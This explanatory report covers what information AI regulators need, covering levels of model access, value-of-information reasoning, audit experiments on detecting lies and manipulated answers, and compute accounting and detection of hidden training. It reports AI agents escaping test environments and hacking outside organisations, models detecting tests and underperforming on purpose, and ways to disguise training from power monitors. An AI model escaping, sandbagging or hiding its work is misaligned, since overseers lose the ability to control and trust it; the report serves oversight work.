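# What information AI regulators need, and whether access to model weights adds value

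## What a regulator can ask to see, and why it is disputed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nearly everything a government would want to know about a frontier model is stored on the developer's computers, including records of the computing power used to build it, the data it learned from, test results, internal memos about its risks, logs of what it has done in use, and the model itself.

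Governments have started to ask for some of this information. The European Union's AI Act requires transparency and risk reduction, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the state quarterly summaries. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers have limited information about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy the most advanced models, particularly those that companies use internally.

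### From data to release

Developers and the workers they hire start building a model by gathering text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out some of the harmful content and put the rest into a form that the model can learn from.

Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a learned number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A frontier model has billions of weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. To process text, the network first turns it into numbers. Each unit then multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the products and passes on a result. These intermediate results are called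 activations. They are computed anew for every input, while the weights stay the same.

The weights are useless at the beginning of pre-training. The network predicts, for example, the next word of a text, and the training software measures the error. The software calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient), then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, a run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

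Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's behaviour, makes it useful. Developers fine-tune a model by training it on good examples, or by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a program's checks. They usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who obtains the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Many recent models have also learned to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. This text is in plain language, so an examiner can read it, unlike the weights, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

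Before releasing a model to customers, the developer adds other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run programs. Tests of the model alone can therefore give different results from tests of the finished product. Anyone, including a regulator, can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most of the dispute is about closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's website or programming interface.

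Companies also use their models internally, often well before release, and no public launch marks when this use begins. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the few public statements about it. Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

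Every step leaves records behind:

| Step | Typical records |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Lists of sources, filtering rules, licences and opt-outs, the datasets themselves |
| Training run | Run metadata (dates, chips, hours, location, number of operations), code and settings, saved copies of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, instructions to human raters, successive versions of the model |
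| Testing | Scores, transcripts, notes on how the testers set up each test |
| Use inside the company | Logs of requests and actions, lists of who has access, alerts from monitoring software |
| Release | The published description of the model, risk assessments, minutes of the decision to launch |
| Use by customers | Deployment logs (what people asked, what the model wrote and did), incident reports |

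The law requires developers to disclose only some of this. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), since August 2025 developers who release a general-purpose model in the EU have had to provide technical documentation, usage information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The rules are looser for developers' internal use of models. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for some account of that use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what the account should disclose.

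### Degrees of access

Examining a model is different from reading records about it, and examiners can have different levels of access to the model. The usual names for these levels come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software.

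With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the model refuses a task, the examiner can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have done it.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. The examiner might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and so discover that it was almost as likely to answer as to refuse. The examiner may also see some activations.

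White-box access lets an examiner make full use of a model's internals, including its activations and gradients, and fine-tune it. The examiner can train away the model's refusals and repeat the task, or use gradients to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. This work can run on the developer's machines without the regulator holding a copy of the weights. Keeping a copy on the regulator's own machines raises separate questions of security and control.

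Information about the developer's process differs from all of these because it concerns the company as much as the model. It covers training methods, source code, internal test results, deployment plans and the reasons behind decisions. In the example, it might show that the developer's own staff had already run the same test, got a worrying result and changed the test, which an examiner with all the weights but no documents would miss.

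### Five decisions that need information

A regulator must first determine which companies the rules cover. Rules for frontier models commonly apply above some amount of training compute, so the regulator needs to know when a large training run is planned, under way or finished. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before frontier training runs. As the risks grow, companies could have to submit a full risk assessment and eventually request approval, as is required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

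The next decision, whether a model may be released and on what conditions, has to be made quickly and about a model that few outsiders have used. A US order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for the testing in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In Europe, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, access depended on companies' willingness to grant it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. The British government's AI Security Institute had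 already tested Mythos directly.

Regulators must also judge whether a developer keeps its commitments. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Such promises concern how a company behaves, so questioning its model will not show whether it kept them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, generally favour black-box audits but concede that such audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or establish whether it follows best practice.

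After an incident, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, seeking more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), in the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model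 involved.

The remaining decision is about pace. A government that wants its rules and defences ready in time needs to know how fast capabilities are moving, and public releases give a delayed picture, because the strongest model in a company may be one that nobody outside has used. Charnock and colleagues suggest several signals:

- scores of internally used models on tests of AI research and software engineering
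- the share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal ones
- how long those models work without a human steering them

A shift of computing power and staff towards internal use could mean that AI is taking over more of AI research. Publishing figures on this might prompt competitors to speed up, so Charnock and colleagues propose giving the more sensitive ones to regulators in private.

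### The dispute

Auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues call the dispute unresolved. The sharpest disagreement is over access to model weights, but there is also disagreement over what outsiders may publish afterwards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies can publish, even though both have publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter from outside experts, backed by the AI pioneer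 Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

One side argues that model weights are of little use to a regulator. Nobody can simply read billions of numbers, and interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, is far from a full explanation. Holding a copy is dangerous because a thief could run the model and train away its safeguards. This side also argues that regulators seldom need a copy. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit and consider full access to the whole training process often unnecessary. Goyal and colleagues measured how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, and found that more queries generally improved the estimate more than seeing the internals did.

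Supporters of deeper access reply that a regulator given only documents and outputs sees only what the developer chooses to show. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, but it improved when given access to internal layers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even an honest developer's results can mislead. An examiner who works on the developer's machines also has to trust that they are running the right model, which is the argument for a separate copy.

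## Match the information to the decision

How much access a regulator needs depends on what it has to decide. Records of computing power may settle whether the rules cover a company, but they reveal little about whether the company's model could break into a bank. A regulator can start from the decision and work back to the request:

1. Write down the decision.
2. Write down the claim that the decision rests on.
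3. List the ways in which that claim could be false.
4. For each of them, find the cheapest information that would show it.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a model. The developer claims that the model cannot find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software without an expert's help. The list might look like this:

| How the claim could be false | Cheapest information likely to show it |
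|---|---|
| The model refused tasks that it could have done | The same test on a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests |
| The testers gave the model too little time or too few tools | The testers' notes and transcripts, then a longer run |
| The developer tested a different version from the one it will release | Records that identify both versions |
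| The developer left out a worrying result | A full list of the tests it ran, and interviews with the staff who ran them |
| The model recognised the test and did badly on purpose | Its chain of thought, then its activations |

Only the last row calls for a look at the model's internals, and only if the chain of thought leaves the matter open.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a similar exercise for institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. The institution states the claim it relies on, supplies the evidence and explains where the evidence stops applying. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution has to narrow its use of the AI, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. One of their examples is a hiring tool that accurately predicts how long employees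 stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness goes beyond the evidence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers.

They also explain why more data sometimes doesn't help. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything an auditor can observe, and let z be a hidden fact the auditor cares about. A theory of how z relates to the observations is a conditional distribution q(z | o). Multiplying it by p(o) gives a joint distribution over z and o. Summing this over z gives p(o) again, whatever q was. Theories that disagree about z can therefore fit the same observations perfectly, and more observations of the same kind can't show which theory is right.

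A regulator can't tell from a model's refusals, even ten thousand of them, whether the model could have done the task. Testing a helpful-only model can settle the question because it provides a different kind of observation. When no such observation is available, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action is justified under every remaining explanation. If the regulator would demand the same safeguards whether or not the model can do the task, it can act without finding out.

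### A worked example

Information has value only if it could change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used optimally. The value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal. It is zero if they would do the same thing whatever the signal was.

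The numbers in this example are illustrative. A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. It can test the model through the ordinary interface, which catches 60% of models that have the capability, or ask for deeper access, which catches 85%. Both tests raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. Writing p for the prior chance, s for the share of cases the test catches and f for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

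chance of danger after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

It is easier to see with 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Ordinary interface | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 60 | 85 |
| Dangerous models missed | 40 | 15 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Clean results | 895 | 870 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 57% | 65% |

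If the regulator allows release only when the chance of danger is below 3%, the ordinary test can't change its decision. The regulator would block the model without a test, and would still block it after a clean result, because the chance of danger would be 4.5%. A clean result with deeper access brings the chance down to 1.7%, so the regulator would allow release. If the limit is 10%, a clean result from either test is enough, so a regulator with a clean ordinary test doesn't need deeper access.

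Before anyone has run a test, deeper access has value even with the 10% limit, because it would catch 25 more dangerous models in every 1,000 than the ordinary test. A 10% limit implies that releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, because the expected losses from releasing and blocking are equal when the chance of danger is 10%. If blocking a harmless model counts as one unit of loss, the regulator expects to lose 900 units over 1,000 models with no test, 405 with the ordinary test and 180 with deeper access. With the 3% limit, a dangerous release is about 32 times as bad as a needless block, and the expected losses are 900, 900 and 530 units. Compared with the ordinary test, deeper access therefore reduces the expected loss by 225 units with the 10% limit and 370 with the 3% limit, which the regulator can weigh against the cost of access.

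Medicine has a well-developed version of this reasoning. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor should rule out the disease without a test if its probability is below the testing threshold, and treat at once if it is above the test-treatment threshold. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this to HIV-infected patients in Uganda. If a patient's probability of tuberculosis is only moderately high, the doctor would not treat after a negative Xpert result. If it is so high that the doctor would treat despite a negative result, there is no need to test.

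The invented regulator has a 3% limit, so by the same formula, the ordinary test can change its decision only if the prior chance of danger is between about 0.3% and 6.8%. Deeper access widens that range to about 0.2% to 16.4%.

These ranges are useful because nobody can measure the prior precisely. If the regulator's experts put it anywhere from 5% to 15%, a clean result with deeper access satisfies all of them, so they don't need to agree on a number. The catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous models a test would catch, is just as uncertain. With a 10% prior, the deeper test has to catch at least 74% of them for a clean result to meet the 3% limit. A regulator should therefore ask how the catch rate was estimated, because it is usually harder to establish than the test result.

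The limit depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives a case where it should be low. Malaria can kill a young child and effective treatment is fairly cheap, so where the disease is endemic and no test is available, fever alone justifies treatment. A regulator has similar grounds for a low limit when a release could do severe harm and delaying it would do little.

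### What the information costs

EU law requires regulators to make this kind of comparison. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. The paper covers two kinds of burden: the resources a test consumes, and its intrusiveness, such as a need to see sensitive parts of the model or to interrupt its use.

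Their example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. Three existing tests are relevant:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and simple to run. It shows the model the section of code that contains an artificially planted weakness, which makes the task much easier than a real attack.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but testers must set up and coordinate several systems.
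- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of weaknesses, gives the firmest statistics and appears to cost the most.

A model that fails when it has been shown where to look is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success on such an easy task is only weak evidence of danger. The regulator can therefore begin with HonestCyberEval and require a more expensive test only if the result is worrying or unclear. This assumes that the test measured the model's full ability. If the model refused, or performed worse because it detected the test, its failure is no reassurance, and a harder test through the same interface may also underestimate its ability.

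Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody has a settled method for deciding when two tests are equally effective, or for weighing what a test reveals against the burden it imposes. They leave the final choice to scientifically informed judgment.

The value of information also depends on how long it takes to get. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways a regulator might decide whether to restrict a chemical. In the first, the regulator has a target level of risk and asks for more data as long as the target lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its risk estimate. In the second, it adds up the expected costs of illness and of controls and chooses the cheapest option, so it can always decide with the data it has. People remain exposed to the chemical while a regulator waits for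 a test, so the paper subtracts the cost of delay from the value of the result.

The US Environmental Protection Agency used this method to compare a five-day animal study of gene activity with the traditional two-year rodent study. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, the short study was the better choice in most of the scenarios, even though its results were presumed to be more uncertain. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares hypothetical tests by their cost per correct regulatory decision. Making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more than making it five times more certain. Certainty mattered about as much when the regulator had to distinguish small differences in risk.

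The comparison with AI has limits. The EPA could check its short study against a large body of animal results, and found close agreement, but regulators of frontier models have no comparable record for their quick tests. A delay before release also doesn't expose the public to the model, although the developer's own staff may already be using it. The case for a quick, imperfect answer is much stronger once a model is on the market or after an incident.

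### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, after considering what they could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. Developers can get very different models from the same data and procedure, because the outcome also depends on other choices and on the random initial weights. Information about how a model was made is therefore only suggestive, while the trained model's answers are evidence about the system people will use.

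Information about how a system was built can still expose a bad decision early. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have forced the company to justify the formula or drop it.

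Black-box access also has practical advantages. It reveals little of the developer's technology, and the same audit works on a redesigned model as long as the inputs and outputs have the same form. However, some frontier models can tell a test from real use, and a developer could tamper with the answers, so the results are not guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Cen and Alur describe them as guaranteed, though they list protection against manipulation among the problems still to solve.

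They treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much access an auditor needs beyond this minimum. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the law presumes that a developer complies, the auditor must prove otherwise, so the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible. Under the opposite presumption, the developer has a reason to disclose. In the worked example, a 3% limit and a 10% prior amount to a presumption against release. The developer can't get its model approved on the ordinary test, so it has a reason to offer deeper access.

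A vague rule can leave open what an auditor should presume. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and calls for enough data for "statistically significant" results, but it doesn't specify which hypothesis the auditor is testing. An auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can find significant evidence of bias, but not of fairness. Failing to find bias is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the audit was to detect bias if it existed.

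### How far one resource can replace another

An auditor who can't see a model's internals might compensate by asking more questions or by analysing the answers with more computing power. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues, Cen among them, published experiments that measure how far this works. They simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to carry out the audit, and they vary three things together:

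- **Access:** the probe first gets only the model's output, then the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data:** the number of queries to the model, or of transcripts.
- **Compute:** the size of the probe.

The researchers trained probes 64 times for each combination of model access and amount of data, then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data. A company that refuses to open its model could then offer more queries instead.

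**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each making a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. With all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly.

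**Manipulated answers.** In the experiment with the dishonest developer, the probe must detect responses that belong to a different input. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and all probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final prediction.

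The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The simulated developer chose a substitute input that gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. In an earlier version, it took the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model was unsure about those inputs, so an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A more determined developer might fabricate the activations too, and the auditor would then have to check whether they were consistent across many queries.

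**Lies.** The last task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and had to say whether a simple statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

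With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer they reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
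|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

More data fully made up for the missing layer on Mistral and Gemma, but fell far short on Qwen. A rule that sets the level of access based on experiments with one model could therefore be wrong for another.

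The 0.90 is slightly better than pure black-box access would give, because those probes used a summary of the word probabilities. With only the text of the replies, the average was 0.86. Nearly all the remaining gain came from the activations of a single layer, which a developer could supply through an interface without handing over the weights.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models that denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, models that chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons, and models that misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama and Mistral probes peaked at 0.57 and 0.56 with word probabilities and dropped to 0.49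 and 0.47, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. On average, more training transcripts also made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on new lies.

This may be because the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probes weren't given the instruction, but the model was, so the instruction could have left traces in the activations. A model that deceives without being told to would have no instruction to detect. For a regulator worried about that kind of deception, 0.67 is the more relevant figure, though it too comes from lies that researchers had provoked and labelled. Neither figure can be used directly in the worked example, because an AUROC doesn't determine what share of lies a probe would catch at a 5% false-alarm rate.

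The experiments cover only part of what a regulator might request. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers, and the results on lying come from open models of 24 to 72 billion weights answering benchmark questions. The results are a lower bound on what each level of access can achieve, since a better probe might do more with the same information.

Access in these experiments means reading activations. The simulated auditor could not fine-tune the model, use its gradients or choose each query based on the last answer. Fine-tuning matters most when the auditor suspects that a model is hiding a capability, and results from reading activations may be a poor guide to the value of fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the programming interface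 did not.

They did not test internal documents or deployment logs either, though they suggest that researchers could add both to the same framework. Until someone does, there is no measurement of how useful access to a hidden layer is compared with access to a developer's internal memos. A regulator that can negotiate access to only one has to judge which item on its list of ways the claim could be false is most likely.

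## Compute, training-run records and chip use

Facts about a training run are the least burdensome information a regulator can request. A report contains only a few numbers and names. The developer knows most of them before the run starts, because it has to book the chips, and other companies hold records that can confirm them. The report reveals few secrets, since it contains no data, code or weights. There would be few reports to file or read, because the handful of companies that can train a frontier model do so at most twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

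A minimal report on an imaginary run might look like this:

| Item | Example | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.6 × 10^25 expected in total | Nobody, but the chips and dates give an estimate |
| Chips | 20,000, each capable of 10^15 operations a second | The seller or the cloud provider |
| Dates | 1 March to 22 April | The cloud provider and the electricity company |
| Site | One named data centre | The electricity company; satellite images also show it |
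| Owner and user | A cloud provider owns the chips and the developer rents them | Both parties to the contract |
| Next planned run | 2 × 10^26 operations, starting within six months | Chip sellers and cloud providers, if the developer has ordered or booked |

### Counting the operations

Training compute depends mainly on the number of weights in the model, N, and the number of tokens it learns from, D. A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Learning from the token takes about four more. The software has to calculate how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the activations, and each calculation costs about as much as processing the token did. This gives the standard formula:

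training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only these active weights. For a model with 200 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including safety evaluations, on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so this model is covered. It is below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and in several US bills. The formula is a good approximation. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported.

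The hardware provides a second estimate. The imaginary developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of their peak:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

(3.6 × 10^25) / (8 × 10^18) = 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days

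The run would pass the EU's threshold on its fifteenth day, and the same cluster would need about 145 days to reach 10^26. If the developer reports a 52-day run but the cloud provider billed it for 100 days, the regulator should ask what the chips were used for during the other 48 days. The regulator needs only the total compute for this check, so the developer can keep N and D secret.

The chips' assumed peak speed and the percentage of it they reach both need evidence. The run takes 69 days at 30% of peak speed and 42 days at 50%. Peak speed itself depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives Nvidia's figures for its older A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A report should therefore give the number format and the measured percentage of peak speed.

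A developer can also lower its reported compute total without stating a false number, for example by leaving out abandoned branches of the run or the larger model that generated the training data. This could keep much of its work out of the regulator's view. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting discarded branches, repeated computations, data curation and any "teacher" model whose outputs trained the new one.

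### Records that other people hold

Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute without the developer's help. By about mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Where possible, it calculates compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Developers of closed models often publish neither, so Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of 2.2 would still put the imaginary model between the EU and US thresholds, but a fivefold error could put it on the wrong side of either. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which do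 extra computing when they answer.

Cloud providers have better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes how these providers could help a regulator by keeping records, verifying customers' identities, distinguishing training from other work and adding up the compute each customer uses. A provider's bill shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not which model the customer trained. This check is weaker for Google and Meta, whose AI labs use chips their parent companies own, because the same company writes both the lab's records and the chip owner's.

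Chip sales also provide information, but with larger gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, accounts for only 15% of the chips. Companies that own chips also may not use them to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

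The imaginary cluster would draw about 20 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Satellite detection matters most for a treaty, where a state might conceal a data centre. A domestic regulator usually knows who its frontier developers are and can ask them where their data centres are.

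### Measuring what the chips are doing

Neither a bill nor a photograph shows whether chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and ambitious way to find out. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each run to prove that the run had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. The design aimed to keep models and data confidential, but it depended on solving several technical problems, including how to write such a proof. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed for methods that read the chip itself still doesn't exist.

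Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since tested simpler signals that chips already produce, such as power and memory use. They trained a classifier to detect hidden training, using more than 1,400 labelled recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that it averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty ways of disguising training, but only 42.6% on the hardest. The readings also pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from a legitimate job.

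Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their detector separated training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the software updates the weights. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When a detector was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of training for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the hardest one. Adding a rule for spotting the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The results come from a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

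A power meter on the whole building is less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 87% of runs over a day against the best disguise the paper found. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93–267% more compute for the same result. The method has not been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and any other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

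Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on A100 chips, assuming a perfect meter and an honest declaration of the main job. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. When the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions, with the tightest restrictions on the operator, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

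The imaginary cluster could perform 9 × 10^25 operations in 52 days at its peak speed. If those shares held for it, the 41% would be 3.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a second run as large as the first, and the 5.9% would be about 5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore can't check a reported total from electricity use alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence for such checks.

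### The American attempt

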